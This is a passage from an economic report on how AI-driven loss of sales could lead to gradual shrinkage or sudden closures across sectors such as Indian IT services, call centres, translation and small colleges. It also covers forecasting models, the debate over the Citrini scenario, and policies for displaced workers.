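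It is unclear how much further search traffic will fall. After a study of eight leading British publishers, their trade association expected Google search traffic to halve by the third quarter of 2027 (Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). But the Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026) found that many newspaper executives believed they had already absorbed the worst of the decline. If they are right, the papers that are still open have been through the steepest part and may survive, as most newspapers survived the earlier loss of classified ads.

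### IT services, and what happened at Wipro

India's big IT services companies write, test and maintain software for clients abroad. Almost all of this work is exposed to AI, and few clients need a particular company to do it. On an exposure index, these companies look at risk of collapsing as Blockbuster did.

Their finances are very different from Blockbuster's. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives operating margins for July to September 2026 of 24% at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), 21% at Infosys, 18.2% at HCLTech, 16.5% at Wipro and 14.8% at Tech Mahindra. All five firms grew by 0.6% to 7.2% from a year earlier, after adjusting for exchange rates. The largest have long held more cash than debt.

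Clients are asking for lower prices because AI makes the work quicker, and HCLTech's managers talk about "AI-related deflation". If every Wipro client got a 10% discount tomorrow and the company couldn't cut any costs, its margin would fall from 16.5% to about 7%. TCS's margin would fall from 24% to about 16% under the same conditions. Real discounts arrive more slowly, because clients usually sign contracts for several years and can bargain hardest when a contract ends.

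Staff numbers can fall in the meantime, as they did at Wipro. Its workforce shrank by 6,716 in one quarter (Tripathi's *The AI Casualty Ledger* (2026)), or almost 3% of roughly 240,000 people. Revenue from IT services was flat at $2.61 billion and the margin rose by half a percentage point (IANS's *Wipro Q2 net profit falls to Rs 3,200 crore* (2026)). Wipro's technology chief had said earlier that AI was doing the equivalent of 20,000 employees' work, and that those employees had moved to other jobs in the company (Free Press Journal's *Wipro AI Initiatives Boost Productivity Equivalent To 20,000 Employees, Says CTO*).

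Wipro could have shrunk this much without dismissing anyone. At Infosys, 12.7% of IT services staff resign each year, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). At the same rate, about 7,600 people would leave a company of Wipro's size every quarter. Wipro had hired only about 1,000 new graduates this year by October, against 7,500 in the whole of last year, so most of the fall could come from not replacing people who left. AI may be the reason it didn't need to replace them, but weak demand would have the same effect.

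The other companies are hiring. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the top five added 16,055 employees between April and September, up from 3,097 a year earlier, although the research firm UnearthInsight estimates a net gain closer to 11,000 to 12,000. The year-earlier figure was low because TCS had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. HCLTech's workforce fell by 3,292 between April and June while its profit rose, and then grew again (webindia123's *HCLTech's workforce declines by 3,292 in the April-June quarter*, 2026).

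The mix of IT staff is changing. Neeti Sharma, who runs a recruitment company, told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring among people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support. Hiring for AI, cloud and security jobs is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring as a whole has fallen by 3%. Wipro's chief executive, Srinivas Pallia, says AI is "expanding the market, not shrinking it" (Gandharv (2026), in *Wipro CEO*), but Wipro's revenue rose only 0.6% in a year, which gives his view little support so far.

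If Pallia is wrong, the industry will probably decline slowly, as each renewed contract brings in less money and companies hire fewer graduates. Infosys has 332,542 employees. If it stopped hiring and people kept resigning at 12.7% a year, its staff would fall by about half in five years, without any layoffs or a year of losses. In practice, fewer people would resign if other jobs became scarce, and the rate is already down from 14.3% a year earlier. The industry employs nearly 6 million people in India, about 1% of the country's workforce, and much of India's urban middle class depends on it. Young engineers who couldn't get a first job would bear most of the loss.

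### Call centres and the Philippines

Call centres can shrink much faster. Their work is more repetitive, most of their cost is wages, and resignation rates of 30% to 40% a year are common. At 35%, a call centre that stops hiring loses half its staff in about 19 months. Dismissals are also fairly cheap. In the Philippines, an employer that replaces workers with labour-saving equipment must pay them at least a month's wages for each year of service. For an agent with two years' service, the employer recovers the minimum payment from two months of saved wages.

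Call-centre companies therefore resemble Company B, except that agents rather than freelancers bear the loss. If a bank moved half its calls to an AI system, several thousand people in Manila could lose their jobs within a year, while the outsourcer would shrink but stay profitable. A planner who tracked only company failures would miss these job losses, the fastest in the sector.

Call-centre companies are vulnerable mainly because of their debt. Teleperformance, the largest, had an operating margin of about 15% in 2024, before one-off items, and almost half a million employees. Teleperformance and its rival Concentrix each bought a large competitor in 2023, after which Concentrix owed nearly $5 billion. If calls moved to AI quickly, a company like this might cut its agents in time and still fail to refinance its debt. Its buildings and software are worth little without contracts, so its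 lenders would probably keep the remaining contracts running through a reorganisation rather than liquidate the company.

There is some evidence that call centre companies will not lose their clients all at once. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and shares in Teleperformance, one such company, fell by about a fifth in a day. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive admitted that cutting costs had hurt quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the shift to AI may only have been delayed.

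The Philippines has more at stake than India. Outsourcing, mostly call centres, employed about 1.8 million people there in 2024, nearly 4% of workers, and brought in about $38 billion, roughly 8% of the economy. If half of those jobs disappeared within three years, 900,000 people would be looking for work, many of them in the same few cities. Local shops and landlords would suffer too, as in Banerjee and Wang's model. A country can therefore suffer a sudden shock even if every company in the affected industry survives.

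### Advertising, translation and staffing agencies

These three kinds of agency have similar names and quite different costs.

An advertising agency's main cost is salaried staff, and it can lose a client that occupies hundreds of them with a few months' notice. In the first half of 2025, revenue at the British group WPP, excluding costs passed on to clients, fell by 4.3% on a comparable basis. Its headline operating profit fell by more than a third, and its margin dropped from 11.5% to 8.2%. Profit fell faster than revenue because staff costs are largely fixed in the short term, and severance pay reduced it further.

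AI probably caused little of that loss. WPP had lost several big clients and others were spending less, while its French rival Publicis was growing by about 5%. The danger from AI is that clients will make simple adverts themselves with tools from Google and Meta instead of hiring an agency. When an agency group gets into trouble, a rival usually buys it for its client list and cuts the duplicated jobs. Omnicom took over Interpublic in November 2025 and soon afterwards announced about 4,000 job cuts. Small independent agencies have no such buyer, and their owners tend to close them quietly.

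The translation agency's decline probably starts when a large client asks for machine translation with a quick human check, at half the old price. The agency can stop using most of its freelancers at no cost, but it still needs its editors to check the machine output, and each job brings in much less. After a second client does the same, the agency is losing money. It may cut its editors from forty to fifteen soon enough to survive, or the owner may close it when the lease ends.

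A small loss of revenue can cause a large fall in profit at a translation company. At RWS, a large publicly listed British translation group, revenue fell by about 2% in the six months to March 2025, while adjusted profit before tax fell by about 60%. RWS was spending more on new products as well as earning less on each job, so lower prices can't explain the whole drop in profit. The company is still operating, and it has a large network of freelancers as well as software and patent services that don't depend on price per word.

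The strongest reason to doubt that translation will collapse suddenly is that the trade has survived about twenty years of free machine translation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that without Google Translate, the United States would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023, with nearly all of the difference due to slower growth. Newer systems can do work that Google Translate did badly, so past survival is only moderately reassuring. Courts and government offices often require a certified human translator, but that protects only a small part of the market. Because translation agencies are small and numerous and seldom borrow much, they would probably close one by one over several years, with freelancers losing work well before any editor does.

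Staffing agencies, which supply temporary workers, have very thin margins. Randstad, the largest, kept about 3% of its sales as operating profit in 2024. But about 80% of what clients pay goes to the workers' wages and related costs, which stop when the assignment ends. Of every 100 in sales, the agency keeps 20, spends 17 on its own recruiters and offices, and earns 3. Its break-even fall is therefore 3/20, or 15%, slightly more than that of Company A, which has an 8% margin. Ranking sectors by margin alone would put staffing at the top of the list, even though most of its costs fall with sales.

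Revenue at Robert Half, an American agency that specialises in office and finance staff, fell from about $7.2 billion in 2022 to $5.8 billion in 2024, and its net profit fell from about $658 million to $252 million. It remained profitable because it started with a high margin for the industry, had almost no debt and cut its own staff. Most of the fall came from higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom. The number of temporary workers in the United States dropped from about 3.2 million in early 2022 to about 2.5 million in 2025, far more jobs than would be lost among the agencies' own staff if the agencies closed.

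### Small colleges that depend on tuition

A small private college in the United States has nearly the opposite cost structure. Hardly any of its costs fall when a student leaves, because it still needs the buildings, the heating and the chemistry professor, who may have tenure.

Suppose a college has 1,000 students, 250 in each year, who pay $20,000 each after discounts, and it runs a surplus of 2%, or $400,000. If every new class has 225 students instead of 250, the college loses $500,000 in revenue in the first year, more than its surplus. By the fourth year it has 100 fewer students and $2 million less in annual revenue. The full loss takes four years to arrive because the larger classes are still enrolled, which gives the college time to find savings or a partner, though an optimistic college may spend its reserves instead.

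College closures are often abrupt because a college learns in spring how many students will come in autumn and then has to decide whether it can promise them a full year. The University of the Arts in Philadelphia, which had nearly 700 employees, announced on 31 May 2024 that it would close on 7 June.

In a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Robert Kelchen, Dubravka Ritter and Douglas Webber estimated how many more colleges would close if enrolment fell by 15%. As many as 80 more could close if the fall came all at once, while about five more would close each year if it were spread over five years. The same loss of students therefore does much less damage when it is gradual, which is roughly consistent with research on sticky costs.

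AI has played a small part in college closures so far. The number of Americans finishing high school peaked around 2025 and is likely to fall by about 13% by 2041, which alone will close many colleges. AI could add to these closures if school-leavers decide that a degree no longer leads to an office job, or if employers start to accept cheaper courses. Accreditation gives colleges some protection, since only approved ones can offer degrees that qualify for federal student aid, but it doesn't stop applicants from choosing a bigger university or skipping university. A small extra loss from AI could determine when a shaky college closes.

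### Partnerships

Law firms and consultancies look very exposed to AI because they sell expensive advice, much of it written by junior staff, and an AI system can now produce many of the same first drafts. Many of these firms have some protection because their owners work there and are paid from what remains after expenses, so the owners' income can shrink when revenue falls.

Suppose a law firm bills 100 a year, spends 60 on junior lawyers, other staff and rent, and divides the remaining 40 among its partners. If it loses 10% of its billing and cuts nothing, the partners get 30 instead of 40, but the firm can still pay its creditors. An ordinary company that paid its senior people the same 40 as salaries would lose 10. The partnership therefore has time to shrink over a few years by hiring fewer juniors, which leaves it with a higher proportion of partners.

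The cushion is thinner than 40, because partners can leave and take their clients with them. If a rival offers them 35, they may start to leave once their share drops to 30, and each departure leaves fewer people to cover the rent and the juniors' pay. Dewey & LeBoeuf, a New York firm with over 1,000 lawyers at its peak, failed this way in 2012. It had borrowed money and promised many partners fixed pay, which turned its cushion into a fixed cost. When profits fell short, partners left in large groups and the firm was gone within months. A partnership without debt or pay guarantees should be able to absorb a fall in revenue, but one with either can fail faster than an ordinary company.

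Law firms have a further protection, because in most places only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice or appear in court. This keeps an AI company from taking the whole market directly, but three licensed lawyers with good AI tools could still undercut a firm of three hundred. Consultants don't need a licence, and their clients can do without advice in a bad year. Even so, McKinsey shrank from about 45,000 employees in 2023 to about 40,000 in 2025 without any threat to its survival. Growth during the pandemic explains at least part of the decline.

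### How the sectors compare

The table rates how strongly each factor pushes a sector towards sudden closures. "High" under margin, for example, means a thin margin, and "high" under law means little legal protection. An asterisk marks a rating based on published figures or rules, usually for the largest companies, which may be sturdier than smaller ones. The other ratings are judgements. The ratings shouldn't be added up, because a sector that AI can't take customers from is safe from AI however much it owes.

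| Sector | Revenue AI can take | Fixed costs | Thin margin | Debt due soon | Customers can leave | Little legal protection | Likely path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large news publishers | Medium* | High | Low* | Low* | High* | High | Repeated cuts, local titles close |
| Websites that live on search visitors | High* | High | High | Low | High* | High | Quick closures, few jobs at each |
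| Indian IT services | High | Medium* | Low* | Low* | Medium | High | Fewer graduates hired, slow shrinkage |
| Call centres | High | Low* | Medium* | High* | Medium | High | Fast job loss, some reorganisations |
| Advertising agencies | Medium | High | Medium* | Medium | High* | High | Mergers and job cuts, small ones close |
| Translation companies | High* | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium | Freelancers lose work, then scattered closures |
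| Staffing agencies | Medium | Low* | High* | Low | High | High | Temporary workers lose jobs, agencies survive |
| Small tuition-dependent colleges | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium* | Sudden closures, mostly for other reasons |
| Law partnerships | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low* | Fewer juniors hired, rare sudden failures |
| Consulting partnerships | High | Medium | Low | Low | High | High | Fewer juniors hired, smaller firms |

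## What cost structures mean for forecasting the pace of disruption

Whether a sector shrinks or collapses depends on its companies' costs, margins and debts. Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs count tasks and don't include companies, so they can't account for companies running out of money.

### How most forecasts work

Forecasters typically rate which tasks AI can do, assume a curve for how quickly employers adopt it, and estimate how many jobs the automated work represents. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) describes Anthropic research finding that employers use AI for only a fraction of what it could do, so the adoption curve largely determines the forecast's dates.

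*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the US economy up to 2030. In its middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030, and employers use it 40% of the times those tasks come up. AI therefore does 12% of the work, at a cost about 36% lower. Some of this use replaces workers and some makes them faster. The model then subtracts any new tasks that AI creates for people and assumes that lower prices bring back half of the work that faster workers save.

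In this scenario, white-collar employment falls by about 4% and unemployment reaches 4.6%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the mildest scenario, AI does 4% of the work and jobs hardly change. In the most extreme, AI does nearly a third of the work, white-collar employment falls by more than 20% and unemployment approaches 12%. Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is.

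In the scenarios, what AI can do and how widely employers use it both follow S-shaped curves, so the effects build up smoothly, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out business cycles, financial disruption and differences in how well companies can adopt AI. Their forecast could therefore be right about how much work AI does in 2030 but fail to predict a wave of business closures.

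### One rate of decline, three industries

Suppose every company in an industry loses 3% of its original sales volume each year, and closes when its total loss reaches its break-even fall. If the break-even falls follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (a measure of how spread out they are), the share of companies that have closed after $t$ years is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{3t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

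where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table compares a clustered industry, whose companies are much alike, with a spread-out industry that has the same average, and with a sturdy industry whose companies can lose far more sales.

| Year | Sales lost | Clustered (average 12%, standard deviation 2 points) | Spread out (12%, 8 points) | Sturdy (30%, 8 points) |
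|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.1% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 9% | 7% | 35% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 15% | 93% | 65% | 3% |

A forecast that only counted tasks would give all three industries the same result, about 15% fewer jobs after five years.

Closures in the first two years don't distinguish the clustered industry from the sturdy one. The spread-out industry looks the most alarming in those years, and about 7% of its companies were already losing money before the decline began. But its decline is more gradual than the clustered industry's, with an average of 12%. Its worst two years account for roughly 30% of its closures, compared with 87% for the clustered industry.

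The number of companies near break-even is more useful for forecasting than the number that have already closed. At the end of year two, another 6-point loss of sales would close half of the clustered industry but only about 1% of the sturdy one.

In real industries, leases that end in different years would spread closures out, while a recession or a shared refinancing date would bunch them together.

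### When customers move to the survivors

The example is too pessimistic in one respect. By year five, clients still want people to do 85% of the original work, but the clustered industry has hardly any companies left to do it. In practice, many clients of a closed company would move to one that is still open.

Suppose companies close one at a time and the survivors share the customers who move. The table shows how many companies have closed by year five.

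| Share of a closed company's customers who move to survivors | Clustered | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 65% |
| A fifth | 23% | 32% |
| Half | 12% | 20% |
| All | 7% | 13% |

Even if only a fifth of the customers move, the clustered industry no longer collapses. Its companies are so alike that a little extra business keeps most of them above break-even, and closures rise slowly, from 3% by year three to 23% by year five and 52% by year eight. This is a strong argument for the gradual view, and it applies to any industry whose customers still want people to do the work.

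The rescue fails if many companies close in the same month, before their customers have had time to move, or if customers treat a closure as a reason to try AI. If the survivors lost business worth a fifth of each closed company's sales, closures in the clustered industry would start to cause one another midway through the third year, when only about 5% of companies had closed, and no company would survive. Falling prices also weaken the rescue, since each customer a survivor wins brings in less revenue.

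### Dates and probabilities

The spread of break-even falls deserves as much attention as the average. Raising the average from 12% to 15% delays by one year the point at which half the companies have closed. Narrowing the standard deviation from 8 points to 2 nearly triples the share of closures that occur in the worst two years. Sector reports usually give an average margin, which doesn't show the spread.

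The rate at which customers leave is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 2% to 5% a year, a company that breaks even after losing 12% of its customers would become unprofitable in about two and a half to six years. Suppose an analyst also sees a 40% chance that the companies are tightly clustered and, if they are, a 30% chance that hardly any customers would move to survivors. Multiplying the two gives a 12% chance of a collapse.

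The analyst could forecast that the industry will probably have 10% to 25% fewer jobs by the end of 2031, with about a one-in-eight chance that most of its companies close within two years of each other between 2029 and 2032. A single average would be less useful because it describes neither outcome. If jobs fall by 15% in the gradual case and 93% in a collapse, the weighted average is about 24%.

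### Warning signs

The table lists possible signs of a collapse in the order they should appear. The lead times are rough judgements, based on the order in which a loss of customers affects the different parts of a company's accounts.

| Sign | Lead time | What would be worrying | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer renewals | 1–3 years | Clients across the industry renew for less work or shorter terms | A company drops unprofitable customers, as Getty did when it ended free trials |
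| Prices | 1–2 years | Prices fall faster than costs | AI has cut costs by just as much |
| Pay offered to new staff | 1–2 years | Offers fall in exposed jobs but not elsewhere | A hiring boom has ended |
| Profit margins | About 1 year | Margins fall at nearly every company while few close | Severance pay or spending on new products |
| Interest cover | 6–12 months | Cover falls because sales are falling | Interest rates rise, or a company borrows for a takeover |
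| Closure notices | 2 months or less | Several companies in one industry give notice within months | A company closes one site and keeps the rest |

Some indicators can also fail to reveal a real problem. Margins can rise while customers leave, as at Reach, and salaries may hold steady until jobs disappear. Closure notices come too late for most workers to prepare. A company's loan due dates show when it might fail, but not whether it will.

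False alarms are a serious problem because collapses are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 exposed industries will collapse, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those that collapse and 20% of those that don't. It would appear in 23 industries, and only 4 of them would collapse. If an analyst required two independent signs, about 7 industries would qualify, and roughly 3 of those would collapse. The gain in accuracy would be smaller in practice, because a recession sets off several signs at once.

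### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Tawil's (2026) review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts forecasters into the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Anton Korinek, an economist who now works there, are among those alarmed about AI's effect on jobs. They expect AI to do most white-collar tasks within five to ten years, employers to prefer it to human workers, and too few new jobs to replace those lost. Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In this view, most employers survive but lay people off, though Tawil adds that new companies built around AI could speed up the layoffs. The view would look wrong if AI became reliable at whole jobs and companies used it widely, yet employment and pay in those jobs held up for several years.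 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. This is evidence about only the first part of Amodei's one-to-five-year period.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, and the economist Daron Acemoglu expect AI's effects to take decades because AI is unreliable and companies are slow to reorganise. An AI system that is right 99% of the time may still need a person to check all its work, which uses up much of the saving. But slow reorganisation protects jobs only if every competitor is equally slow, so AI-based companies steadily taking clients from established ones would suggest faster disruption.

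Some of the patient group's evidence is already out of date. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, on which the best AI system matched professionals on 4.17% of freelance projects in March 2026. By July the figure was 16.1%. The argument about slow reorganisation doesn't depend on that test, though. The patient view is also compatible with collapses in particular trades, since Narayanan and Kapoor list "massive job losses in specific occupations" among AI's large-scale risks.

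Optimists expect AI to create more work than it removes. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to do this, while the economist David Autor thinks it is possible if employers and governments make the right choices. They assume that companies will use their savings to sell more and move staff to harder tasks. One study Tawil cites found that Finnish companies that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23% because they used the machines to make new products. The outcome optimists expect requires customers to buy much more when prices fall. It would be in doubt if prices dropped but sales volume stayed flat and new companies grew without hiring.

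In an experiment that Tawil also describes, start-ups randomly chosen for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This could mean that new business will create jobs or that established companies will lose customers. Researchers would need to know where the extra revenue came from to tell which is right.

Tawil notes that the views could come true in sequence, with slow change until a breakthrough removes an obstacle. He recommends tracking tests of AI on real work, early adopters' spending on AI, wages, job adverts and, as a noisy signal, financial markets. His list includes no direct measure of how many companies are close to losing money.

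### The Citrini scenario and its critics

Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) is the account closest to the collapse argument. It is a fictional report from June 2028 in which US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

The story starts with a software salesperson who expects to raise a client's price by 5% at renewal. The client instead gets a 30% discount just by making a believable threat to build its own version with AI. Software companies then start a price war, and clients that have cut staff cancel subscriptions. ServiceNow cuts 15% of its workforce in October 2026 and spends the savings on AI. In April 2027 the rating agency Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software companies' debt, and in September Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. New claims for unemployment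 benefit reach 487,000 a week in the same quarter.

Citrini assumes that threatened companies adopt AI fast, unlike Blockbuster or Kodak, and that this makes things worse because each company's cuts take customers away from another. Most of the job losses in its scenario therefore happen at companies that survive, at least at first, though debt pushes some companies into default.

ServiceNow's actual share price fell 19% in late October 2026, close to the 18% in the scenario, but one company's share price is weak evidence. The scenario's important dates are in 2027. If software clients keep renewing at close to full price until then, and indebted software companies can refinance, the scenario's account of how companies fail will be wrong.

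In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Noah Smith takes no position on which companies AI will ruin. He thinks their ruin is unlikely to crash the economy, and he points out that Citrini gives no explicit model of how it would. An industry could collapse without a recession, so evidence against an economic crash is not a reason to forecast fewer industry collapses.

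The trading firm Citadel Securities disputed both claims. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its argument that adoption follows an S-curve and that replacing office workers would need so much computing power that its price would rise until people were cheaper. The firm also reported that job adverts for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier. The argument about computing costs would fail if AI use kept growing fast while the price of AI work kept falling, as it has so far. The job adverts are better evidence against a general fall in demand for programmers than against trouble at particular software companies.

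Citadel also argues that cheaper production leaves consumers with more to spend. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, says that falling prices normally dampen a shock because people buy more, and that Citrini never explains why this wouldn't happen. Citrini's defenders point to Britain's early industrial period, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Neither argument shows what would happen to a single industry, because shoppers who save money on software may spend it on holidays.

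### The case for slow attrition

Infosys could halve its staff in about five years without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Such attrition lowers a company's fixed costs, so the company can survive a larger loss of sales than it could if its payroll stayed the same.

Several of Citrini's critics expect change to be slow for other reasons. Loeber, in *Contra Citrini7*, warns against underestimating institutional momentum. The economist Raghuram Rajan, writing in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, thinks that inertia will slow change outside a few sectors such as software, and that established companies have an advantage because customers trust them to provide reliable service. If a few AI developers dominated, he argues, they could charge companies high prices and keep most of the savings, but he considers it more likely that developers will compete, which would let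 companies cut their own prices and expand.

The slow-attrition view assumes that companies stay profitable long enough for people to leave, and that people leave the parts of the company where work is disappearing. If AI takes over a translation agency's French work, the agency will still have too many French editors even if its German editors resign. People also resign less when other jobs are scarce, so attrition slows when companies most need to shrink.

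A lasting rise in closures among exposed companies would count against this view, and so would experienced staff being dismissed faster than they resign. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes slower hiring, which fits the view. But we would also expect slower hiring in the clustered industry during its first two years, when companies are losing sales but almost none have closed.

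## Policies for gradual job loss and for sudden closures

An agency can shrink without dismissing anyone by leaving posts empty when people retire. If it closes, its editors can lose a large part of their pay for years. How much they lose depends partly on how many other people are looking for work at the same time.

### What losing a job costs

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) compares workers who kept their jobs with Pennsylvanians who had spent at least six years with one employer and left it between 1980 and 1986 as it closed or cut at least 30% of its jobs. In the late 1970s, people who would be displaced at the end of 1981 earned about $2,800 a year less than the comparison group. By 1986 the gap was about $8,000, so displacement had cost them roughly $5,200 a year, or 24% of their earlier pay. Workers who found a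 job in the same industry also had large losses.

These figures probably understate the losses. The study left out the quarter of departing long-serving workers who had no later earnings in the state's records, because some had moved away or become self-employed. Including them would have made the losses about 15 percentage points larger.

Workers lose more earnings after a layoff when unemployment is high. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records to study men who had worked at least three years at a larger company. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years' earnings over the next 20 years, with future pay discounted at 5% a year. When unemployment was above 8%, they lost 2.8 years' earnings. For a man earning $60,000, the loss would be $84,000 in the first case and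 $168,000 in the second.

Davis and von Wachter excluded companies that closed completely, to avoid mistaking record errors for closures. Jacobson and colleagues included closures but grouped them with other mass layoffs. So neither study shows that a closure is in itself worse than a layoff, and the evidence that speed matters comes from weak job markets. The collapse of one industry may barely change the national unemployment rate, but it can leave a town with a weak job market. Jacobson and colleagues found especially large losses in depressed areas.

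Most of displaced workers' earnings loss comes after they find new work, and unemployment benefits don't cover that part. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, found that workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession lost earnings mainly because their hourly pay dropped and recovered slowly.

### When retraining can't keep up

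*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares slow and fast adoption of the same amount of automation. In the model, AI eventually automates 35% of the work in the economy, and adoption takes either 14.6 or 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of that level. Total displacement equals 31.5% of the workforce on both paths, but annual displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce on the slow path and 8.75% on the fast one.

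Displaced workers join a queue to retrain and find a new job. This takes about ten months on average when the system is empty, a figure based on US training records. But instructors, places and counsellors are limited, so there is a ceiling $Z$ on how many people can finish in a year. If $U$ people are in the queue, the number finishing per year is

$$Z\left(1-e^{-1.26\,U/Z}\right)$$

In the main case, $Z$ is 2.6% of the workforce a year. The table shows how long people would wait if the queue stayed the same size and nobody gave up.

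| People in the queue (% of workforce) | Finishing per year (% of workforce) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 years |

People in the queue can also leave the labour force for good by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. Leaving becomes more attractive as the wait grows and as the arrival of many retrained workers at once lowers pay in the industries that are hiring. On the slow path 8% of displaced workers leave for good, compared with 26% on the fast path.

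The 8% is an input from a 2024 government survey of displaced workers, and the model produces the 26%. The ceiling on training capacity is also an assumption. Levy Yeyati accepts that nobody has measured it, and he set it equal to the slow path's peak. With half that capacity, 24.4% leave even on the slow path, and 45.3% leave on the fast one. On the slow path, halving capacity therefore does almost as much harm as tripling the speed of adoption, so training capacity is worth attention even if governments can't control the speed of AI.

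Each extra displaced worker also makes everyone else in the queue wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates that, at the slow path's peak, this delay costs the others 1.29 years of average earnings, which employers have no reason to consider when they decide how fast to automate. Doubling the capacity cuts the cost to 0.31 years.

The model doesn't include companies, so it treats a job lost in a closure like any other. It also describes a shock to the whole economy. If a country lost only its translation agencies, the queue for training would barely be noticeable. But training is mostly local, and a city that lost several call centres in one year could run out of training places.

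### Help that needs a living employer

Under short-time work, such as Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, a company cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. This lets the company reduce a normally fixed cost when it needs to. If the translation agency put its forty editors on a four-day week, it would save $480,000 a year on salaries of $60,000 each, nearly its entire profit in a good year.

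Subsidizing shorter working hours suits a temporary fall in sales. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's scheme saved many jobs during the Great Recession. But the least productive companies were the most likely to use it, and when the shock lasted, it kept workers from moving to better employers. If an agency's clients have switched to AI for good, a four-day week mostly delays its workers' search for other jobs.

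Retraining by the employer has a similar limit. Wipro could move people out of work that AI had taken over because it had other jobs for them. The agency has few other jobs to offer, and none once it has closed.

So both measures suit gradual job loss. They can even prevent some closures, if a company uses them while it still makes a profit.

### Help that survives the employer

Unemployment insurance pays people directly, so it works whether the employer shrinks or closes. In the United States, most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. Employers fund it through a payroll tax that rises when they lay people off, but a company that has closed stops paying the tax, so the remaining employers cover its former workers' benefits.

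Freelancers usually get no unemployment benefits, although in translation they lose work first. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced a bill that would help them, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would require every state to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks and replace at least 75% of earlier wages, up to a cap no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Someone earning $60,000 would get up to $865 a week. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would also add an allowance for jobseekers outside the normal system, such as gig workers, and up to 26 more weeks of support for people who retrain after technology displaces them. The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but the bill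 would still need President Trump's signature.

Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. If an editor goes from $60,000 to $45,000, a scheme that pays half the difference gives her $7,500 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied a US scheme open only to displaced workers aged 50 or over, comparing people just above and just below that age. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years. The researchers estimate that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. The scheme addresses the kind of loss that Lachowska and colleagues found, but it paid for only two years, up to $10,000 in total, whereas the Pennsylvania workers were still losing about $5,200 a year after five years.

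A closure can also leave people without wages they have already earned. Every EU country must have a fund that pays wages owed by insolvent employers, but the United States has no such federal fund. Staff of a bankrupt American company can claim up to $17,150 each in recent pay ahead of ordinary creditors, but lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first. An agency with few assets might have nothing left to pay its editors.

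Pensions are better protected. The federal Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation pays traditional company pensions, up to a limit, when the company can't. This matters most at older employers, such as newspaper groups. Newer companies usually pay into individual accounts, which belong to the employee and which the company's creditors can't take.

### Notice of a closure

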